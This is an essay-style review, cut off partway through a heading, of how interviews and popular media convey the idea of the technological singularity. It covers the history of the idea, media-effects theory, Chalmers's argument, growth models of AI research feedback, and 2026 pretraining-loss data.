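# How Interviews and Popular Media Shape Public Understanding of the Technological Singularity

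## The singularity and the media that carry it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology advances so fast that nobody can foresee its consequences for human life. In most versions of the idea, artificial intelligence (AI) exceeds human intelligence and from then on drives the pace of invention. The idea has a technical literature, but most people never read it. They learn about the singularity from interviews, podcasts, magazine features, documentaries and popular books, often in the words of futurists (people who publicly forecast long-term technological change) or executives whose companies build AI. How much these media change what people believe is an empirical question. Answering it requires first distinguishing the several claims that writers have called the "singularity", because a retelling can describe one accurately and misrepresent another.

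### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Most later versions of the singularity argument rely on one made by I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War. Good stated it in full in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), but it had forerunners. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes Turing's 1951 expectation that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and traces Good's own idea back to 1959.

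Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

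"Unquestionably" is too strong. An intelligence explosion depends on how much better each new machine is and how long it takes to design, and neither follows from the fact that a machine can design a better one. Good also became less confident about the outcome. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat describes finding a biographical note from 1998 in which Good suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

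Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence. The mathematician Stan Ulam recalled an earlier conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity", but von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) treats superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, which he describes as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

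Vinge listed four routes to the singularity. Computers might "wake up", large networks might do the same, people might become so closely joined to their computers that they count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The last two would enhance people, and Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than creating pure AI. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

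Vinge's essay is more hesitant than its reputation suggests. He conceded that the singularity might not happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, the computers of 1992 could have fallen short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off and no machine would ever wake up. The abstract leaves this out and states flatly that the means to create superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years and that the human era will end shortly after. Even before journalists covered the essay, a reader who stopped at the abstract would have come away with a stronger claim than the one Vinge defended.

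Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, brought the idea to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005, Kurzweil Library online copy), describes the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil bases his prediction on exponential growth in information technology. Unlike Good, whose machine leaves human intelligence behind, he expects people to keep up with their machines by merging with them, and he thinks the machines will ultimately be human too.

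### Three meanings of one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a theorist of AI risk, sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools in a short essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He gave each school a modest "core" claim and a "strong" one.

| Meaning | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to the future. | Progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies with fair precision, AI included. |
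| Event horizon | Once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from anything people have known. | Only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one could say what it will do, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop. | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence shoots upward until it meets physical limits. |

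Yudkowsky put Kurzweil in the first school, Vinge in the second, and both Good and himself in the third. The three core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. In the essay's example, a forecaster extends Moore's law, the observation that chip performance doubles roughly every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. This forecast contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which rules out such predictions. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, which holds that progress would stop following the old curve as soon as faster minds took over the work.

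Kurzweil accepts one meaning of "singularity" and rejects another. *The Singularity Is Near* rests entirely on accelerating change, but Kurzweil finds it "difficult, although not impossible" to look past the event horizon. Kurzweil holds that people can make meaningful statements about life on the other side, and the book makes many. It also points out that growth rates stay finite throughout, so the change looks like a "rupture" only to people who have not enhanced themselves. Vinge, by contrast, wrote of science-fiction writers running into an "opaque wall" across the future. An article that cites both as agreeing that "the singularity is coming" overlooks that they mean different things by the word.

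Eden (2016) offers a more conciliatory reading in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, finding that all careful accounts share three elements: acceleration, some discontinuity in human history, and superintelligence. This fits Yudkowsky's view that the core claims are compatible. But Eden also distinguishes a singularity of machines from a singularity of enhanced humans. Writers often present the machine version as a mortal danger and the human version as a way to escape disease and ageing. Eden complains that the popular press mixes the two up, which would leave readers unsure whether the singularity is supposed to be dangerous or beneficial.

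Yudkowsky also complained about the press. In this account, someone reads a blog post about a newspaper article about the singularity, takes away none of the three theses, and invents a fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", in which some odd technical people believe that something huge but unspecified is going to happen. The account is funny, and it is also a testable hypothesis, but Yudkowsky gave no count of how many readers reach this interpretation.

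### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Three technical terms come up in nearly every interview on the subject, and speakers often slide from one to another.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a broad range of mental work, while narrow AI does a particular job, such as driving a car. Because there is no agreed test for AGI, two guests on the same podcast can predict AGI arriving twenty years apart and disagree only about what counts as AGI.

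Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field; Good's ultraintelligent machine is an early version of the idea. Vinge distinguished "weakly" superhuman minds, which are human-like minds running very fast, from "strongly" superhuman ones, which are qualitatively better. He doubted that speed alone could produce the strong kind, since a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence covered only the weak kind.

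Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes AI systems better, is the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops that could drive it: better software, better chip technology and greater chip production. Software has the shortest delays, and chip production has the longest because it requires building factories.

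The definition doesn't specify a speed. A forum answer, *What are the differences between a singularity*, cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who considered an intelligence explosion "very likely" but predicted a slow takeoff, meaning a gradual climb instead of a sudden jump. So a person may expect AGI soon, expect AI to speed up AI research after that, and still doubt that anything deserving the name "singularity" will follow, a view that a headline with a single date can't convey.

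### From essays to podcasts

Good first made his argument in talks to specialists in 1962 and 1963, and for two decades it stayed mostly among them. Vinge took the singularity to a general magazine in January 1983, with an opinion piece in *Omni*. He calls it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own writings. His novel *Marooned in Realtime* followed in 1986. Vinge presented the 1993 essay at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, and *Whole Earth Review*, a counterculture magazine, printed a slightly changed version that winter. Kurzweil's book appeared in 2005. *Life, but not as we know it* (Goode, 2018), a study of AI in the popular imagination, ranks it as the most popular and influential book on the subject.

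Video came next. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* recalls a 2008 interview with Yudkowsky on Bloggingheads.tv, a website of recorded conversations, which the interviewer says did not go well. In 2010 the Science Channel broadcast a documentary in which the physicist Michio Kaku told viewers that most experts agree the singularity is inevitable. Goode objects that the hypothesis is controversial on scientific and philosophical grounds. The programme ends with Kaku promising a room of fans with toy light sabres that people will become "like the Gods".

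The best-known landmark in print is the February 2011 cover of *Time*, which ran the line "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal" for a profile of Kurzweil by Lev Grossman. Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* reported that the cover appeared on every edition worldwide, and found only one comparable recognition, a mention on the cover of *GQ* in December 2009. The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* then reduced the profile to its "five most extreme predictions". Kurzweil's book had been more careful than the cover line. It said people would be able to live as long as they wanted, which Kurzweil called "a subtly different statement from saying we will live forever".

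Long-form interviews, which run from half an hour to several hours with little editing, are now a main channel for ideas about the singularity. Kurzweil gave such interviews to the podcast hosts Lex Fridman in 2022 and Joe Rogan in 2024. The format gives speakers room to qualify and reconsider their claims, which a magazine cover line does not. Listeners may still forget those qualifications, and clips cut from the recording may omit them.

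People have usually seen films about hostile AI before they encounter the idea of the singularity. *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999) show machines that turn on their makers, and Goode finds journalists using Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, both as shorthand for the danger and to mock people who worry about it. Eden points out that almost all serious writers on the singularity reject the robot uprising scenario. The danger they describe comes from AI that is indifferent to people and pursues some other goal at their expense. Critics still attack the film plot, and have even attributed it to writers who had taken care to reject it.

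### How media can affect understanding

Communication researchers have three standard ideas about how media influence an audience, and each predicts something different about the singularity.

*Agenda-setting* concerns what people think about. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 registered but uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) reported that the voters' priorities matched those of the news media. The match alone does not show that coverage shaped the voters' priorities, since editors also try to print what readers already care about. If agenda-setting applies to the singularity, heavy coverage should make people rank the subject as important, whatever they think of it. Attention is limited, and Goode worries that talk of a coming superintelligence draws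 notice and research money away from more plainly credible problems, including the harm that ordinary algorithms already do.

*Framing* a subject means selecting some aspects of it and stressing them. Audiences tend to think along those lines, and a frame can have this effect without any false statements. EBSCO's reference article *Agenda-setting theory* ranks framing as nearly as important as the choice of topics. In singularity stories, technology often either serves or enslaves us, and machines either save humanity or end it. Goode finds that the hopeful and fearful versions both fail to ask who will own and oversee the technology. Both also treat the outcome as inevitable, which gives people who accept them little reason to ask what they could do about it.

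*Cultivation* is the slow effect of repeated exposure to media. George Gerbner, an American communication researcher, developed the idea in the 1970s to explain why heavy television viewers tended to see the world as more violent than it was. On this account, one *Terminator* film doesn't change anyone's mind, but forty years of films about hostile robots might determine what people picture when they hear "AI". Cultivation is the hardest of the three effects to establish because heavy viewers differ from other people in many ways besides their viewing.

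All three concern audiences, but a forecast can matter without persuading the public if it persuades investors or officials. The *sociology of expectations* deals with that case. It studies how people in science and technology produce and circulate promises about the future, often informally, as *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* describes. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that promises give technical ventures much of their momentum, especially before a product exists, when backers have nothing else to go on. Brown, writing about biotechnology, describes researchers caught in cycles of hype and disappointment.

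AI companies have made promises through demonstrations as well as words. Boston Dynamics, a robotics firm, released videos of its machines that spread widely online, and Goode reads them partly as a bid for publicity and funding. An executive who forecasts AGI on a podcast may likewise be trying to both inform listeners and attract investors. That possible motive is a reason to ask for the evidence behind the forecast, though it does not prove the forecast wrong.

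### Simplification, distortion and the five parts of a forecast

Every popular account leaves things out, so omission alone is a poor test of whether an account misleads. A more useful test distinguishes *simplification*, which leaves out detail but stays true to what the claim's author argued, from *distortion*, which changes the claim, for instance by dropping a condition or swapping a definition.

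Much of Good's paper concerns a "subassembly" theory of how the brain works. Popular retellings can skip this theory without harm, because the argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on it. But omitting the proviso about docility distorts the paper by turning a conditional statement about the last invention people need make into a promise. Barrat observes that writers frequently leave the proviso out. Vinge quoted it, but Kurzweil, in the most widely read book on the subject, reprinted the passage at length and ended it with a full stop just before the proviso.

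The comparison can be more exact for forecasts, because a complete forecast has five parts: the event, the date, the probability, the conditions and the evidence. In an invented example, a researcher says on a podcast, "If chip supply keeps growing, I'd give it one chance in three that AI runs most of our lab's experiments by 2035, judging by how fast it took over our coding." The next day a website runs the headline "AI will replace scientists by 2035, says top researcher".

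| Part | Podcast | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI runs most of one lab's experiments | AI replaces scientists |
| Date | By 2035 | By 2035 |
| Probability | One in three | None; "will" reads as certainty |
| Conditions | Chip supply keeps growing | None |
| Evidence | How fast AI took over the lab's coding | The speaker's standing |

The headline kept only the date. If it had left out only the evidence, it would have simplified the claim without changing it, though readers would have had less to judge it by. But leaving out the odds and the condition turns a minority chance into a certainty, and the headline also describes a different event. Some cases are harder to classify. "AI could run most lab experiments by 2035" keeps the uncertainty, but "could" covers both one chance in three and one in a thousand, and a claim about one lab has become a claim about all labs.

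The comparison also has to start from what the speaker said, because many forecasts are already incomplete when journalists hear them. Vinge predicted a specific event between 2005 and 2030, gave a rough statement of his confidence ("I'll be surprised"), cited a trend in computer hardware as evidence, and gave some account of what might prevent the event. Kurzweil's chapter mostly states what will happen and when, without giving odds. A headline saying that something "will" happen by one of Kurzweil's dates therefore does not misreport him, though it may mislead readers about the future.

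## What the technical literature argues

Good asserted that an intelligence explosion would follow the first ultraintelligent machine, but did little to show why each step should lead to the next. The philosopher of mind David Chalmers (2010) tried to supply that reasoning in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. He laid the argument out in premises so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails, but he did not claim to have a proof. He uses "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion, so his argument does not depend on Kurzweil's curves.

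### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" matches an average person, "AI+" exceeds every human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far above the most intelligent people as they are above mice. He argues that people will build AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+.

Each premise in Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system from using its capacity to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban or lack of interest. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or the machines themselves may choose not to build successors.

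The main argument for human-level AI is that if the brain is a machine, engineers will eventually simulate it closely enough to reproduce a person's behaviour, and such a simulation counts as AI. A supporting argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it much faster. Chalmers thinks the most important objection is that the brain may not be wholly mechanical, because some nonphysical process might affect what people do. He replies that the evidence points the other way, though he doesn't regard the matter as settled. John Searle's more famous objection is that a machine could act intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers avoids it by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since machines with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not they had minds.

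In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers later answered 26 commentaries on the paper. One commentator, Arkady Plotnitsky, suggested that the brain might be too complex to simulate in the time allowed. Chalmers replied by allowing roughly a century for cells and their connections, another for any remaining structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" were not science. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a stronger objection, to the argument from evolution. They argued that intelligence may have evolved through extraordinary luck, and that anyone able to ask the question must live somewhere it did evolve. Chalmers accepted that the evolutionary argument should play only a secondary role.

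Chalmers's premise that AI will lead to AI+ relies on an extendible method, meaning one that developers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction doesn't qualify, and neither does brain simulation on its own, since a more faithful copy of a brain isn't more intelligent. Machine learning does qualify, because developers can improve the algorithm or let it learn for longer. Chalmers answers the objection that human intelligence already lies at or near a ceiling by saying that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop there. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method extends without limit, but this premise is the easiest of the three to grant, since it needs only one modest extension, from about human level to somewhat above it.

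Chalmers's argument depends mostly on the step from AI+ to AI++. He argues that if the first AI+ is more intelligent than its maker by some amount, δ, it can build a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, and that enough repetitions of this process lead to superintelligence. This assumes what he calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that any gain in a system's intelligence brings at least as large a gain in its ability to design intelligent systems.

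The main objection is diminishing returns. If a 10% gain in one generation allows only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, which would produce a mildly superhuman machine but no explosion. McDermott presented this as an error of logic, and Chalmers replied that each step in the argument is at least δ by stipulation. The reply is correct, but the argument then depends on that stipulation. Chalmers's case for proportionality is short. He expects a 10% gain to produce breakthroughs worth more than 10%, and he cites the gulf between Alan Turing's designs and an ordinary person's. A comparison between two people cannot show how gains would change over many generations of machines. Chalmers ranks diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle.

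Some other objections were weaker. Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that a computer cannot create a machine of a more powerful computational class, so ordinary AI could never lead to AI++. Chalmers answered that mice, apes and Einstein may all fit within one such class, which leaves plenty of room for superintelligence. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter because human intelligence is rising anyway, with IQ scores gaining about three points a decade. Chalmers calculated that this would add 90 points in 300 years, which might reach AI+ but would fall far short of AI++.

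Chalmers counted about fifteen commentaries that endorsed the singularity or treated it sympathetically, and about seven that rejected it outright. Only three of those seven engaged with his premises in detail. Contributors to a symposium on the singularity don't represent philosophers or AI researchers as a whole, but the count shows that critics often attacked something other than the argument.

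Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that does not require a single scale of intelligence. It assumes that a self-amplifying capacity, such as programming ability, correlates with other capacities people care about, such as scientific ability. If the correlation is weak, programming ability could grow explosively while scientific ability improved slowly. Chalmers also concedes that the argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of it.

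### A growth model of AI research

Chalmers's sequence doesn't specify how long each generation takes. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had proposed a timescale in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a compact version in 1996. In Yudkowsky's version, computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are AI systems running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point computing speed is infinite.

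Economic work on AI research treats this as one case of a more general equation:

dA/dt = c·A^(1+e)

Here A is the level of AI software, t is time and c sets the initial pace. The growth rate of A is c·A^e. If feedback outruns the rising difficulty of new ideas, the exponent e is positive and progress speeds up as software improves. If e is negative, progress slows down as software improves. In the Solomonoff and Yudkowsky story, e equals 1.

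The exponent combines two opposing effects. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, derive their simulation from the semi-endogenous growth model, an economic model in which new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In the model's simplest form, progress depends on research effort raised to a power λ, which is below 1 if extra researchers get in one another's way. Progress also depends on a second power, β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software has the same effect as adding researchers, so effort rises in step with A. The feedback exponent is then e = λ − β.

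With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, doubling the software level doubles the research force, which raises output by about 52%. But ideas also become harder to find, so the same effort yields about 24% less. On balance, the growth rate rises by about 15%, and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. The e = 0.2 row below shows this case. All three rows assume that the first doubling takes 12 months.

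| e | 1st doubling | 6th doubling | 11th doubling | Time to 32 times the start | Time to 1,024 times the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 46 months | 70 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| −0.2 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 81 months | 242 months |

At e = 0, growth is exponential. At e = −0.2, the doubling time doubles after five doublings, but progress never stops. At e = 0.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to 12 ÷ (1 − 2^−0.2), or about 93 months, at which point A is infinite.

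That date is very sensitive to e. The model diverges after about 179 months if e is 0.1 and after about 50 months if e is 0.4. Early observations would barely help to distinguish between values of e. The second doubling takes 10.4 months at e = 0.2 and 12 months at e = 0, and ordinary noise in measuring AI progress could easily hide that difference of about seven weeks. A forecaster could therefore get the sign of e wrong and not find out for years.

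The infinity marks the point where the equation stops applying, and it is not a prediction about the physical world either. The equation assumes that e stays the same however good the software gets, but any estimate of e comes from software that people have already built. In the example, the software is already some 260,000 times better than at the start when the nineteenth doubling begins, and that doubling takes less than a month. Even perfect programs can get only so much out of a fixed set of chips, so Davidson and Houlden make the distance to those limits one of the main quantities in their model. Chalmers likewise argues that finite energy alone would stop speed and intelligence from growing without bound. A positive e implies a period of ever-faster progress until some limit takes hold, and that period could be long or short.

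### Estimates of the feedback, and the bottlenecks

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, ask whether the exponent e is positive or negative. Their report for Forethought examines how quickly research effort has improved AI algorithms in the past and finds that feedback could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips. Forethought's researchers express the answer as r, the returns to software research, which is roughly the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the notation above, r is λ divided by β, so e is positive when r is above 1.

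This result is only a possibility, because the historical record comes from human researchers, whose numbers grew over years, while an AI workforce might multiply within weeks. A thousand copies working in parallel would also do less than a thousand times as much useful work as one. Davidson and Houlden include this loss in their model. They also include the initial speed-up from deploying systems that can do all AI research, because a large first jump would bring software closer to its limits sooner.

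Eth and Davidson discuss two more bottlenecks. Training an AI system from scratch takes months, and testing a new algorithm often requires a lot of computing power. By the eleventh doubling in the e = 0.2 example, a full cycle of invention, testing and training would have to fit into three months. If the number of chips stays fixed while the number of AI researchers soars, most of those researchers will be waiting for computer time. If these delays cut λ from 0.6 to 0.3, e would fall to −0.1, each doubling would take about 7% longer than the last, and no explosion would occur.

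Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too, so the bottlenecks could ease as progress continues. This depends largely on whether small experiments can replace large ones. If a method that works in a small model also works in a big one, researchers can keep reducing the compute their tests need. But if some effects appear only at full scale, each discovery of that kind requires a full training run. Past efficiency gains show that much useful work is possible with less compute, but not that the remaining discoveries can be made the same way. Chalmers had already noted that most feedback loops in nature stop because some resource runs short.

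Late in 2025, El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nothing resembling an intelligence explosion had appeared in the data. One chart shows loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) falling smoothly, with no inflection point. But El Louadi calculated the "observed" line from the growth of computing power, using a standard scaling law, instead of plotting measured losses, so the line could not have shown a break even if one had occurred. A second chart sets rapidly rising research spending against shrinking annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains have to shrink as models improve.

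Measured progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested several curves, including a hyperbolic one that shoots up towards infinity. On three of four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That looks like the effect of one new technique, whereas a positive e would make progress steepen continuously. However, a few such increases in slope in quick succession would be hard to tell from a curve.

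The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist splits the trend by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and finds that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people credited Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help write code, but nobody had explained OpenAI's similar speed-up that way, because agents in 2024 were not good enough. The simpler explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale training in reasoning later than OpenAI did. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

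### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published data more directly relevant to the question. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use a shared measure of progress, how well their models learn to predict text during pretraining, and released OpenAI's own figures as a first step. Pretraining comes before the further training that teaches a model to solve problems and answer users.

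Log-perplexity, also known as loss, measures how well a language model predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to compute it. The model processes a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and a lower loss means better predictions.

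OpenAI put GPT-3.5, from 2022, at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91 on a logarithmic scale of next-token prediction error, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and the company expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Converted into probabilities, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, GPT-4 40%, and the mathematical model 47%. The range where the company expects further abilities begins at about 50%. These steps look small, and the numbers alone give no reason to expect mathematical breakthroughs at 47%. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

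Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own computer code that was absent from their training data. METR fitted two straight lines to the results, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's level to the mathematical model's would take almost seven years at the earlier pace and about one at the later pace. Under the scaling laws that El Louadi relied on, steady growth in computing power should produce ever smaller drops in loss, so the data contradict the smooth line in that chart.

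The size of the break is less certain than its direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI admits its test sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and an uncorrected chart would understate progress before 2026 and exaggerate the break.

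The cause of the break matters more for the singularity. If AI systems found the improvements, the loss record is early evidence of the feedback loop. The forum user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and then used computing power that was already available. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat", which is fair because it explains the timing without any feedback from AI. The most useful missing evidence is the plot Raschka wants to see, of loss against training compute, which would help separate the effects of better methods from those of bigger training runs.

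Outsiders have little chance of settling the matter at present. METR received extensive access from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added that even people who had seen this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

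Loss also misses a large part of what makes AI useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's falling loss curve but pointed out that the measure excludes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. OpenAI's record shows the effect. Mowshowitz notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet Epoch's index of capabilities sped up over that period. In 2026 the reverse happened, and loss broke from its trend while two broad capability indices did not. The Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. The date at which AI "took off" therefore depends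 on the measure, much as Chalmers's point about rescaling would suggest, and an interviewer who asks whether progress is accelerating can get opposite answers that are both honest.

### From capability to effects

Even a clear explosion in A would not by itself be a technological singularity, which concerns human life. The growth model leaves out institutions such as hospitals, courts and employers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that these institutions will set the pace of change. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but think society changes only as fast as people and organisations do. The idea goes back to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet, both "normal" despite their enormous effects.

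Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Many people in the AI industry expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. A sceptic answers that drug discovery was never the slowest part, because clinical trials take years, partly for safety and partly because of regulation. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the obstacle, but also ask whether computer simulation could replace some testing and how regulators would have to change to allow it. On this view, people can widen a bottleneck, and how fast they do so is partly a political choice.

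Those who expect a faster transformation reply that a superintelligence would find ways around such obstacles. Whether it could depends on the obstacle. Better planning might shorten the wait for approval, but a trial that checks for side effects after five years takes five years unless someone finds a reliable substitute for waiting. Kapoor and colleagues are more convincing where a delay comes from the need to observe the world or win people's consent. Their case is weaker where AI companies can act alone, most clearly in AI research itself, because an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory would need no regulator's approval unless governments chose to require it.

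Kapoor and colleagues make a different objection about AI research. Most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use tasks with answers that a computer can check, and AI has improved rapidly at those. They see "a growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones. In their first trials, they asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. This is the weak correlation that worried Chalmers, because a system could become superb at improving whatever it can score and remain poor at deciding what is worth trying. However, the trials were early, and the group plans to repeat them as models improve, so failure in 2026 is weak evidence about results in 2028.

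### How complete are the technical forecasts?

The technical works are more careful than a typical headline about some of the five parts of a forecast, but they leave out just as much about others.

| Part | Chalmers | Davidson and Houlden | Pachocki | Kapoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Superintelligence | Much faster software progress once AI does all AI research | An "avalanche" of advances in pretraining | Society changes at the pace of people and organisations |
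| Date | Within centuries | Counted from full automation, which may come "soon" | As soon as 2027 | None |
| Probability | Over one half for human-level AI by 2100; no figure for the explosion | Odds from a probabilistic model | "Conceivably" | None |
| Conditions | No defeaters | AI can do all AI research | None in the forecast itself | Bottlenecks persist as capabilities grow |
| Evidence | Arguments from brains, evolution and past technology | Past returns to AI research | OpenAI's loss record | Cases such as drug trials; tests of AI agents |

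Chalmers defines the event and its conditions carefully, but his range of dates is so wide that nobody now alive could see the forecast fail. He considers a decision not to build such machines the most likely thing to prevent the explosion, but his condition "absent defeaters" sets that possibility aside. A summary such as "philosopher argues superintelligence is coming" therefore omits the part of the claim he was least sure of.

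Unlike most writers on the subject, Davidson and Houlden give odds of an intelligence explosion, but their odds assume that AI can already do all AI research. The overall chance is their figure multiplied by the chance that such systems arrive. For example, if full automation by some date had a 50% chance, and an explosion given full automation also had a 50% chance, the chance of an explosion beginning by that date would be 25%. Anyone who repeated the odds without the condition would put it at 50%.

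Pachocki names the nearest date but gives the least idea of how likely it is, since "conceivably" is as vague as "could" in a headline. The event is also narrower than it sounds, because a run of advances in pretraining is neither AGI nor an intelligence explosion. METR's analysis of the same data describes what happened up to November 2026, and anyone who extends its steeper line into 2028 is making their own forecast.

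Kapoor and colleagues best explain how a new capability leads to changes in society, but their position is the hardest of the four to test. They don't say how long a transformation slowed by bottlenecks would take, so ten years of upheaval and a century of gradual adjustment would both fit their position.

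## What futurists say in long interviews

Since 2005, Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Few forecasters have repeated one argument in public for so long. Because his dates have stayed the same, it is easy to see what else changes when he explains them aloud.

The main comparison is between three interviews with Ray Kurzweil. In 2022, Lex Fridman talked to him for more than an hour and a half in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*. In 2024, Ira Flatow interviewed him on the radio for 17 minutes in Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*. That segment is too short to count as a long-form interview, but it is useful as a contrast. In March 2025, Leo Laporte, Jeff Jarvis and Paris Martineau questioned him for about forty minutes on a technology podcast, in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 810 transcript*.

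### The argument in the books

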